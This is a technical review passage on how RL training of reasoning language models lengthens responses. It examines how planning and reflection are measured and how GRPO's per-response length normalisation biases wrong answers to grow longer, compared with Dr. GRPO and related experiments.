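Countdown may be too small a game to need subgoals. There are at most 192 ways to combine three numbers with the four operations, and 7,680 for four numbers, many of them equivalent. A model that tries likely combinations and compares each with the target will often find the answer without splitting the problem. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task. Their experiments show that the content of the longer text matters, but in this game training favoured search and checking.

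### Telling planning from calculation

Planning is more useful in competition mathematics. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed eight models through training, including some that accept images. They classified every token as planning or execution, using a list of phrases they call strategic grams.

The researchers assumed that a planning phrase such as "let's consider the case" appears in many different solutions but only a few times in each. To build their list, they collected sequences of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions, used a language model to group those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted a token as planning if it belonged to one of these phrases, and as execution otherwise.

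With this division, Wang and colleagues describe two overlapping phases. In the first, the model quickly becomes more certain about execution tokens, such as those in calculations and substitutions. This phase was short or absent in stronger models. In the second, the planning phrases become more varied, while accuracy and response length rise. The measure of variety is what they call semantic entropy,

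$$H = -\sum_{g} p(g) \log p(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is phrase $g$'s share of all the planning phrases the model uses. On this account, length is a by-product of better strategy, because planning, case analysis and self-reflection all take extra tokens. The evidence is a strong correlation between semantic entropy and average length, which, like the joint rise of length and accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, does not show what caused what.

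The phrase list is a bigger problem. Along with "break down the problem" and "the plan is to", it contains "wait", "but", "so", "okay" and "let's double-check", some of which are shorter than the three words the procedure is supposed to require. A model that starts to express doubt in more varied ways will therefore be scored as planning in more varied ways. Suppose "so" makes up 85% of a model's planning phrases at first, and "wait", "but" and "let's double-check" make up 5% each. The entropy is 0.85 bits. If "so" later falls to 40% and the other three rise to 20% each, the entropy more than doubles to 1.92 bits, even if the model has added no new subgoals.

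The researchers also repeated the analysis after deleting a random 30% of the phrases, and the entropy curves kept their shape. This shows that the result does not depend on a complete list. But random deletion leaves the mix of planning and reflection about the same, so it cannot show which of the two caused the rise.

Two other experiments go beyond correlation. In one, Wang and colleagues changed GRPO so that planning tokens received a better advantage than the rest of their rollout:

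$$\hat{A}^{\text{plan}} = \hat{A} + 0.2\,|\hat{A}|$$

For planning phrases, the change raises an advantage of 0.75 to 0.9 and one of −0.25 to −0.2, so the update reinforces these phrases more in successful rollouts and discourages them less in failed ones. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with this change scored 31.0% on AIME 2024 and 89.0% on MATH500, compared with 24.9% and 83.0% with ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little, with differences between −1.4 and +2.1 points on six benchmarks. The phrases on the list do seem to matter for learning in some models, but the experiment boosts "wait" and "the plan is to" equally, so it can't isolate the effect of planning.

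In the other experiment, training encouraged variety in all tokens instead of just the planning phrases. Responses grew uncontrollably longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods, so the added length did not bring the expected benefit.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the errors in failed rollouts. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors during training, which is better evidence of improved planning than a count of phrases. But the categories overlap, because the instructions told GPT-4o to count failures of self-critique as planning errors. The result also doesn't show how planning affects length, since a better plan may be shorter than a worse one.

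### Where the length goes

Planning can have a large effect on the answer while taking up little of the text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences affect the final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and chose ten MATH problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect response. These 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

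GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Calculation accounted for 32.7% of sentences, recalled facts for 20.1%, planning for 15.5% and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, for 14.0%. Most of the rest summarised results or checked them.

To measure a sentence's importance, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it, then compared the final answers. Of the continuations without the sentence, they kept only those that began with something different in meaning from the removed sentence. Planning and uncertainty sentences changed the answers most. Calculations had less effect, probably because an earlier plan had already made them likely, so the model did much the same calculation again. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter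 most, but that method misses the value of plans the model has not yet carried out.

One of their examples can be divided up using the accounting above. The question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first heads for 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, and the right answer is 19. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of finishing with the right answer jumps. The rest of the response goes roughly as follows:

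| Sentences | What the model does | Part of the accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 13–33 | Finds the decimal value, 419,430 | First subgoal |
| 34–41 | Works out that this number needs 19 binary digits | Second subgoal |
| 42–45 | Notices the conflict with its earlier answer of 20 | Check |
| 46–62 | Repeats both conversions to verify them | Checks |

Work on the two subgoals takes 29 sentences, and checking takes 21. The decision at sentence 13 is a clear case of useful decomposition, but it is only one sentence. If training had doubled the number of checks, the response would have grown by 21 sentences without adding a subgoal.

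These labels come from 20 responses by one finished model, so they cannot show whether the share of planning sentences grew during training. The model also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions rather than by reinforcement learning.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) divided a larger set of responses, 400 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 itself, into phases. They again used GPT-4o as the annotator and manually inspected its work. The model first restates the problem and says what it has to find. It then splits the problem into parts and reaches a provisional answer, a phase they call the bloom cycle. In the reconstruction cycles that follow, it reconsiders that answer, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it says it is confident and gives the answer.

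The bloom cycle is usually the longest single cycle because it contains the main decomposition, but a response has only one and may have twenty or more reconstructions. If the bloom cycle takes 600 tokens, ten reconstructions averaging 200 tokens take 2,000. Across the study's four kinds of task, the problem restatement and the final decision each stayed about the same length, and the difference in total length came mainly from the reconstructions.

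Marjanović and colleagues found that most reconstructions are short and revisit ideas the model has already examined, but occasional longer ones try a new way of decomposing the problem. In one example, the model has to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. It begins by treating the three as a block. This leaves six units, which can go around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, giving the correct answer, 720.

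The model then fixes Pierre, one of the three, in his seat and places the other two on either side of him. This gives 240, because it leaves out the arrangements with Pierre at one end of the trio. In the 20th cycle the model tries this approach again and gets 480. If we counted every subgoal, the response would appear to contain a great deal of planning, although the first decomposition had already solved the problem.

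Unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-R1 was fine-tuned on selected and partly hand-corrected solutions before reinforcement learning, so its regular structure may come partly from that selection. The phases describe how a finished model uses its length, but they don't show how the balance between them changed as responses grew.

### Numbered steps

The trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model appears to plan more explicitly. It divides its work under headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", although its only instruction about format is to reason step by step. Tang and colleagues interpret this as "localized forward planning", in which the model sets the purpose of the next passage before writing it.

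A heading such as "Simplifying the PMF Expression" fits the definition of a subgoal reasonably well, because it names a task before the model carries it out. But the model also numbers checks and restarts, so counting headings would mix these with subgoals. The PMF heading comes from a probability problem with eight numbered steps, of which the paper prints five. Three of those five are checks: step 3 verifies that the probabilities add up to one, step 7 tests the result at a known point, and step 8 is headed as a double-check. In a geometry problem about a tank, sections 12 and 13 are both checks. In a third problem, section 8 is headed "Alternative Approach".

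The prompt may explain part of the format, since it includes a request for steps and the pretraining text contains many numbered solutions. Scale or training also made a difference, since Tang and colleagues had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured formatting and self-verification from their 104-billion-parameter model. They also report that a judge model preferred Ring-Zero's reasoning to that of four other strong models on 90 AIME problems. The judge's criteria were clarity and coherence, which good headings would help with in any case.

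This kind of structure does not require very long responses. On AIME problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others. However, its developers also trained it on shortened solutions, which may account for much of the difference.

The resampling method from Bogdan and colleagues could be applied to the headings to test whether the numbering reflects planning. If replacing "Step 2: Simplifying the PMF Expression" with a different heading changed what the model did next, the heading would be guiding the work. If the model did the same algebra anyway, the heading would be closer to a label. Wang and colleagues' phrase list does not separate these cases, because it counts every "## step" heading as planning, even one that introduces a check.

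### Reflection before training

Some of these behaviours are present before reinforcement learning begins. Liu and colleagues tested several base models on their 500 MATH questions and found reflection in the responses of nearly all of them. The most important case is DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This sounds like a post on an internet forum, which is probably where the model learned it. Tang and colleagues suggest the same origin for "brain fart" and similar expressions in Ring-Zero's responses.

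DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions. Training therefore increased a behaviour the base model already had. The same is probably true of decomposition, since the Qwen model in the Countdown study was already setting subgoals before reinforcement learning.

The amount of reflection found depends on the method used to detect it. DeepSeek counted keywords, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time but ignores how each word is used. In one trigonometry problem, DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "Aha! I can use this" and applies an identity. A search for "aha" would count this as reflection, although the model is taking a new step rather than revisiting an old one. To reduce such false positives, Liu and colleagues cross-checked the keyword matches against a language model's judgement.

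Keyword counts also miss many reasoning behaviours. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared keyword counts with GPT-4o's labels of reasoning behaviours during zero RL on DeepSeek-Math-7B. The share of responses with words such as "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively" stayed low and almost flat, while the behaviours labelled by GPT-4o clearly increased. When the researchers read some of the responses, they found that the model often checked its work or changed its approach without using any of the listed words.

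A model judge also makes mistakes. Zeng and colleagues give an example of verification in which a response finds the angle between two lines, and they say it implicitly checks its work by recalculating the dot product and the lengths of two vectors. But the printed solution calculates each of these once, as a necessary step towards the angle, and never goes back to an earlier result, so this is another false positive. The instruction for GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" may encourage such errors.

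Length can also inflate the judge's figures. Zeng and colleagues report the share of responses that show a behaviour at least once, and a longer response has more chances to do so. If every 100 tokens had a 5% chance of containing something that GPT-4o labels as verification, it would flag about 14% of 300-token responses and 46% of 1,200-token responses, more than a threefold rise with no change in how the model writes. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and its rates of verification and enumeration (working through cases one by one) rose three- to fourfold. Longer text could account for most of that increase.

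Longer responses alone could not easily account for the change in Mistral-Small-24B, where the share of responses with verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50%. If the true starting figure was 2%, responses would have to become about 34 times as long to reach 50% at a constant rate per token. Some models therefore do verify and backtrack more often for a given length of text after training, even if they are drawing on something in their pretraining data.

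### When length and behaviour diverge

Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train ten base models, including DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, on about 8,000 problems each from MATH and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The only reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy rose in all ten models, and response length rose in nine. GPT-4o labelled the reasoning behaviours in the models' responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and these behaviours did not follow a single pattern across models.

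| Base model | Response length | Behaviours | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | Rose | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also rose | 12.1% to 20.9%; 18.5% to 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B | Rose | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold or more; subgoal setting changed little | 11.3% to 29.2%; 10.6% to 22.0%; 27.6% to 49.6% |
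| Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Rose slowly | Common from the start, with little change | 40.3% to 55.2%; 45.9% to 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Rose, with much incoherent text | Rare throughout | 5.3% to 18.6% |

In the two larger Qwen models, responses became longer and accuracy rose by about 15 points, but GPT-4o detected hardly any change in the behaviours. In Mistral-7B-v0.1, much of the added text was mixed-language gibberish that often continued until it hit the length limit. The tenth model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 22 points in accuracy with almost no change in response length, excluding responses that hit its token limit.

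Subgoal setting increased sharply only in the two smallest models. This is the study's best evidence that training can add decomposition, but the increase may partly reflect a more basic change, in which the models learned to write out solutions. Weak base models often fail to attempt a problem. When asked for the angle between two lines, the untrained DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote that it was not sure what "the set of points" meant. A very small model that learns to write out a solution in steps will begin to show subgoals for that reason alone. Zeng and colleagues likewise contrast the smallest models with those that could already reason step by step, where subgoal setting changed little.

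Their measure could also have missed growth in the larger models. It is the share of responses with at least one subgoal, so a response with two subgoals counts the same as one with eight. If most of a model's responses already contain a subgoal, the share can't rise much, even if the average number of subgoals doubles. The small change in the larger models is therefore weak evidence that their decomposition stayed the same.

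Measuring $n_{\text{sub}}$ would require counting the distinct subgoals in each response, on the same problems, at several points in training, and counting those in abandoned attempts separately. By counting occurrences per response, Gandhi and colleagues found that subgoals became rarer in the Llama model primed with all four behaviours.

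## How does GRPO's loss favour longer wrong answers?

The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* produced longer responses after GRPO training, yet an analysis using GPT-4o found hardly any change in their reasoning behaviours. Something other than planning or checking may therefore lengthen responses. Liu and colleagues identified a possible cause in the GRPO loss, which divides each response's token terms by the response's length. This weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and strengthens the reinforcement of short right ones.

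### The push on each token

The effect is easiest to see in the first update after the model has written a group of rollouts. The current policy is then still the one that generated them, so every ratio $r_{i,t}$ equals 1 and clipping plays no part. For one question, the gradient of the GRPO objective simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

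The strength of the push on each token is its response's advantage divided by that response's length. Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, so that the advantages are exactly +1 and −1, and each pair has one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Leaving out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for all four, the pushes are:

| Response | Length | Advantage | Push on each token |
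|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.010 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.010 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short wrong answer. Among the right answers, each token in the short one gets ten times the reinforcement of a token in the long one.

The update still makes every token in both wrong answers less likely, so GRPO does not reward a wrong answer for being long. All four responses get the same total weight, but the long response spreads it over more tokens. This affects length because, at each step, the model either stops or generates another token.

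### How a weaker penalty makes answers longer

Consider a response in which the model has already settled on a wrong answer. It can stop at 100 tokens or go on to 1,000 without changing the answer. Let $c$ be its probability of going on, which training adjusts through a score $z$, with $c = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of $\log c$ with respect to $z$ is $1-c$, and the gradient of $\log(1-c)$ is $-c$. The expected push on $z$ from this one decision is

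$$c \cdot \frac{\hat{A}}{1000}(1-c) + (1-c)\cdot\frac{\hat{A}}{100}(-c) = -0.009\,c(1-c)\,\hat{A}$$

The answer is wrong, so $\hat{A} = -1$ and the push is positive, which makes the model more likely to write 900 tokens that don't change the answer. If the settled answer were right, $\hat{A}$ would be $+1$ and a push of the same size would favour stopping. If every token had the same weight, the two terms would cancel and training would not change how likely the model is to stop.

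GRPO's loss should therefore make wrong answers longer and right answers shorter. Right answers will not lose all their working, because a model that skips it on a hard problem usually gets the problem wrong and loses the reward.

The two pushes can act separately only if the text contains some sign of whether the answer will be right or wrong, such as a contradiction or an ugly fraction where the problem suggests a whole number. If the model can't distinguish failing attempts from successful ones, both pushes act on the same score. In this example they then cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

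Even when the push towards longer wrong answers and the push towards shorter right ones stay separate, their effect on average length depends on how often the model is right. The two pushes are equally strong in total, but if 12 of 16 responses are wrong, the first affects three times as many responses as the second, so the average rises. If 12 are right, it falls. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a study from the Chinese company Meituan, also conclude that low accuracy lengthens responses and high accuracy shortens them. They consider the effect in GRPO "not very significant" because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to the gradient.

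The bias also disappears in two cases. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so no answer is penalised. When all the responses to a question have the same length, dividing by that length only changes the size of the update.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Liu and colleagues identify this as a second bias. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest when half the answers are right, and it shrinks as a question becomes very easy or very hard. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result:

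| Right answers out of 16 | Standard deviation | Reward minus mean (right, wrong) | After division (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | +0.94, −0.06 | +3.87, −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.43 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.24 | +0.06, −0.94 | +0.26, −3.87 |

For a question with 8 right answers, the division doubles every advantage. With 1 or 15 right answers, it roughly quadruples them. All 16 responses to a question share the same factor, so the division cannot favour a long response over a short one to the same question. It only changes how much each question counts in an update that combines many questions. This could still affect average length indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to hard questions on which the model writes at length.

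### Why neither division follows from the policy gradient

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues derive the policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline. The weight on each token is $R_i - \text{mean}(R)$, without GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The group average includes the response's own reward, whereas a baseline should not depend on the response. Multiplying the advantage by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size, fixes this, because the result is the response's reward minus the average of the others. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer's advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, which is its own reward minus the others' average of zero. The factor is the same for every question, so it only acts like a slightly different learning rate.

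Division by length cannot be absorbed in this way. Write $b$ for the baseline and treat it as fixed. The expected update then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{|o|}\right] - b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\right]$$

The first part raises the average reward per token, which favours short right answers. The second lowers the average of $1/|o|$, which favours longer responses. For a right answer, the first part outweighs the second because the reward of 1 is larger than $b$. A wrong answer has no reward, so only the push towards length remains. In the ordinary policy gradient, which doesn't divide by length, the second part is $b$ times the gradient of a constant, which is zero, so the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. With the division, the second part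 no longer averages to zero.

Division by the standard deviation has a milder effect. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that in the idealised case of very large groups it replaces the goal of raising $p$ on each question with that of raising

$$h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The derivative of $h$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the factor that the division introduces. By this measure, going from 1% to 2% on a question counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Both goals increase with the success rate on each question, so a model that always answered correctly would be the best under either. They differ when improving on one question lowers the success rate on another. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this scale to plain success probability, but they say that its practical effects are hard to predict.

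Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* for keeping the division by the standard deviation because it adapts the step size to each question. When a question's rewards vary little, its gradient changes slowly as the weights change, so a larger step is safe. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH, models with 1.5 billion parameters did better with the division, mainly in the middle of training. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was not statistically significant. *GPG* (2025), which proposes a simplified training method, reports a 1.4% higher average score with the division.

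Tasks with random outcomes provide evidence against dividing by the standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained with GRPO to predict the probability of an event became far too confident, and removing the division restored reasonable estimates. These results concern accuracy and calibration, so they don't change the argument about length.

Some distortion related to difficulty remains even after both divisions are removed. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines what happens when training keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose the model solves a question 1% of the time. Any group of 16 that training keeps has at least one right answer, so its average reward is at least 0.0625. Before any division, a right answer's advantage is therefore at most 0.94, whereas it would be 0.99 if measured against the model's true average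 of 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't correct it.

### The Dr. GRPO experiments

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops both divisions. Replacing the response's own length with a constant changes one line of code.

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH with each loss. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no term for format or length. During training they tested the models on five sets of maths problems: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

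Response length at first rose along with reward under both losses. When reward began improving more slowly, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On the five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about as good.

The shorter wrong answers fit the derivation well. Training greatly changes which questions a model gets wrong, so its wrong answers before and after training are hard to compare. Comparing two trained models avoids this problem. The two models here were about equally accurate, so their wrong answers probably came from questions of similar difficulty.

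The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That second change gives less weight to very hard and very easy questions, which could also affect length. The derivation makes the length term the more likely cause, but a run that removed only that term would be a cleaner test. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces both biases but makes the gradients noisier.

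Early in training, responses got longer while the reward rose, even without the division by length, so the bias cannot be the only cause of growth in this model. The early growth could come from useful reasoning, from learning to write out a full solution, or from something else that the reward happened to favour.

A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, which is much weaker at mathematics. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised the original model's average on the five benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. The researchers therefore continued its pretraining, first on mathematical web text and then on questions joined to their answers. The resulting model averaged 0.14% before reinforcement learning and 20.7% after.

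With ordinary GRPO, Llama's accuracy and response length rose together, as they had in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length, so most of that growth came from GRPO's loss. Liu and colleagues warn that the GRPO curves alone could give the false impression that long reasoning had emerged in Llama after mathematical pretraining.

### The same division in PPO software

This explanation could also apply to length growth in models trained with PPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide the loss by response length, but Liu and colleagues checked the code of five open-source projects that implement PPO for language models (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five did. Some of this code was older than GRPO.

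"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that the practice of averaging the loss over each response's tokens may have come from pretraining. Pretraining software packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging divides every block's summed loss by the same number. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so averaging gives tokens in short responses more weight.

The early replications SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero therefore show that responses can lengthen without GRPO's way of estimating advantages, but not whether they would do so without division by length.

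### Lengths of right and wrong answers in other runs

The prediction covers right and wrong answers separately, so the most useful experiments report a length for each. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) reported both for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. The puzzles in this experiment had three or four two-digit numbers and a two-digit target. The researchers trained the model on 8,000 puzzles for 300 steps, with five rollouts per puzzle and a cap of 1,024 tokens, and tested it on 1,000 others. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 71%.

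Right answers became only slightly longer. Wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. The growth in average length came mainly from wrong answers, even though their number was falling.

The length bias predicts the later divergence, but not the early fall in the length of wrong answers. The divergence could also come from a change in which puzzles the model failed. By the end of training, it was failing only 29% of the test puzzles, presumably the hardest ones. If harder puzzles lead to longer attempts, wrong answers would become longer on average simply because the model no longer failed the easier puzzles.

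A comparison run helps to separate these explanations. Samineni and colleagues also trained the model by sampling responses, discarding the wrong ones and making the right ones more likely. Accuracy reached 54%, so the wrong answers again included fewer from easier puzzles, but right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. When the researchers also trained the model to make wrong answers less likely, wrong answers again grew much longer. Training on wrong answers was therefore part of the cause.

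Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to two features of GRPO together: all the tokens in a response share the same advantage, and the loss divides that advantage by the response's length. The first feature is not enough by itself, because Dr. GRPO has it too and, by the derivation above, its expected update has no length bias. The experiments by Samineni and colleagues do not test the second feature by itself, since leaving out wrong answers removes everything the model might learn from them, including the effect of dividing by length.

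Another experiment suggests that this distinction matters. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They calculated advantages from complete groups, then updated the model on only the right answers or only the wrong ones. They did this with standard GRPO and again with the unbiased variant from Liu and colleagues. On AIME 2024, they tested each model with a limit of 32,768 tokens and with a limit of 8,192:

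| Trained on | Loss | Accuracy, 32,768 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | GRPO | 34.95% | 29.69% | 5.26 |
| Right answers only | GRPO | 34.01% | 30.26% | 3.75 |
| Wrong answers only | Unbiased variant | 33.18% | 28.28% | 4.90 |
| Right answers only | Unbiased variant | 33.65% | 29.95% | 3.70 |

The drop is an indirect sign of length, because the lower limit affects only responses that would have run past 8,192 tokens. With GRPO, the model trained on wrong answers lost 1.51 points more than the one trained on right answers. The unbiased variant narrowed this gap to 1.20 points but did not remove it, which suggests that the division by length is only part of the reason. On 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the gap narrowed from 2.35 points to 1.68.

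These differences are small, and accuracy under a token limit is a poor substitute for counting tokens directly. Still, most of the gap remained after Mu and colleagues removed the bias. Learning from wrong answers seems to make a model rely on longer responses for other reasons too, so the Countdown result doesn't show that the division causes the whole effect.

The size of the bias should also depend on how much lengths vary within a group. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared two models early in training. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, response lengths for the same problem had a standard deviation of 1.10 times their average. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions, the figure was 0.45. With the sample-level loss, the Qwen model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones and its training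 was unstable, whereas the other model trained stably. Nohara and colleagues attribute the instability to the large differences in weight that $1/|o|$ produces when lengths vary widely.

This suggests that the bias affects base models more than models that already reason at length. A base model may answer a question in one line on one attempt and ramble for thousands of tokens on the next. If another model's responses to a question run from 900 to 1,100 tokens, the largest weight per token is only about 1.2 times the smallest.

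The effect can also be slight. *R²PO* (2026) measured answer lengths on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers averaged 295.3 tokens, up 5% from 281.2 for the base model, while right answers barely changed, from 211.6 to 212.0. The growth in wrong answers fits the prediction, but the sample is small and the run was short.

### Did the bias affect DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

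Liu and colleagues proposed the bias as a possible reason why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer. Whether it affected that model depends first on how DeepSeek's software averaged the loss.

Taken literally, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no length bias, although it does divide by the standard deviation. It uses one ratio for the whole response, so in the first update its gradient is the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over all the tokens, without dividing by the number of tokens.

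The code may not have followed the formula literally. A whole-response ratio is the product of its token ratios. If an update made each token in a 5,000-token response 0.1% more likely, the ratio would rise to $1.001^{5000}$, or about 148, which would exceed almost any sensible clipping limit. The first reinforcement learning stage of the later model DeepSeek-R1 used a clipping parameter of 10, which puts the upper limit at 11. According to that model's paper, a lower setting can cut off the gradients of "a significant number of tokens", which suggests that the software clipped tokens one by one.

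The token-by-token formula in *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's earlier paper, divides by response length. If the code for DeepSeek-R1-Zero still followed that formula, the bias was present. However, *DeepSeek-R1* describes packing responses into fixed-length chunks for training. If the code averaged over whole chunks, nearly every token would have had the same weight and the bias would have been absent. But the code could also have packed responses and still divided by each one's length, so the packing doesn't settle whether the bias was present.

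PPO usually applies the penalty for drifting from the reference model at every token, as part of the reward, so a longer response accumulates a larger penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this may stop responses from growing. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and an average drift of 0.1 per token, a 10,000-token response would lose a full point, as much as it could earn for a correct answer. GRPO puts the drift penalty directly in the loss instead. The growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses therefore depended partly on this design choice, regardless of how the software handled response length.

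On the 500 MATH questions that Liu and colleagues gave to both models, right and wrong answers each grew about eightfold in length. If the bias had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown much more than right ones. The bias favours shorter right answers, so it cannot directly explain why right answers grew.

The growth on easier questions is also hard to reconcile with the bias being the main cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero soon answered 90–95% of level 1 to 3 MATH problems correctly. With so few wrong answers, dividing by response length would tend to shorten the average response to these problems. It might have contributed to growth on hard questions, where most attempts failed.

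The division could still have made right answers longer indirectly. If it made failing attempts longer, some of them would have had time to recover and reach the right answer, and training would then have reinforced those long successes.

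## Why does the same normalization hold length flat in other experiments?

Dividing each response's loss by its length made responses longer in the Dr. GRPO experiments but kept them from growing in the Ring-Zero experiments. Tang and colleagues trained their 104-billion-parameter model under first-stage settings with two losses, a token-level loss and a sample-level loss that divides by length. Responses became much longer with the token-level loss, while their average length stayed flat with the sample-level loss.

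Tang and colleagues designed their training around this result. By the second stage, the model was writing long solutions. They expected the first stage's token-level loss to lengthen the solutions without limit, so they switched to the sample-level loss. Accuracy on AIME 2026 still rose from 88.1% to 92.5% during the second stage, so a loss can restrain length without stopping a model from learning.

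They attribute the growth to the token-level loss, which gives longer responses more total weight. This explanation is incomplete because a long wrong answer also gets more total weight, and since its advantage is negative, the update pushes harder against it. Whether the extra weight favours length depends on whether the right or the wrong responses are longer. The comparison tracks reward and average length but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

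### A model that only decides when to stop

A simple model shows how each loss can lengthen responses in one experiment and shorten them in another. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the policy controls only $u$, a constant probability of stopping at each token. Training adjusts $u$ through a score $s$, with $u = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so raising $s$ shortens responses.

To write a response of $L$ tokens, the policy must continue $L-1$ times and then stop once. The log-probability of the response is therefore $(L-1)\log(1-u) + \log u$, and its gradient with respect to $s$ is

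$$-(L-1)u + (1-u) = 1 - uL.$$

The average length under this policy is $1/u$. Reinforcing a response of average length leaves $s$ unchanged, reinforcing a shorter one raises $s$, and reinforcing a longer one lowers it.

Now take a group of responses with advantages $A_i$ and lengths $L_i$. The advantages add up to zero, which removes one term from each sum. Leaving out constant factors, the push on $s$ in the first update is

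$$\text{token-level:}\quad \sum_i A_i(1 - uL_i) = -u\sum_i A_i L_i$$

$$\text{sample-level:}\quad \sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i}(1 - uL_i) = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

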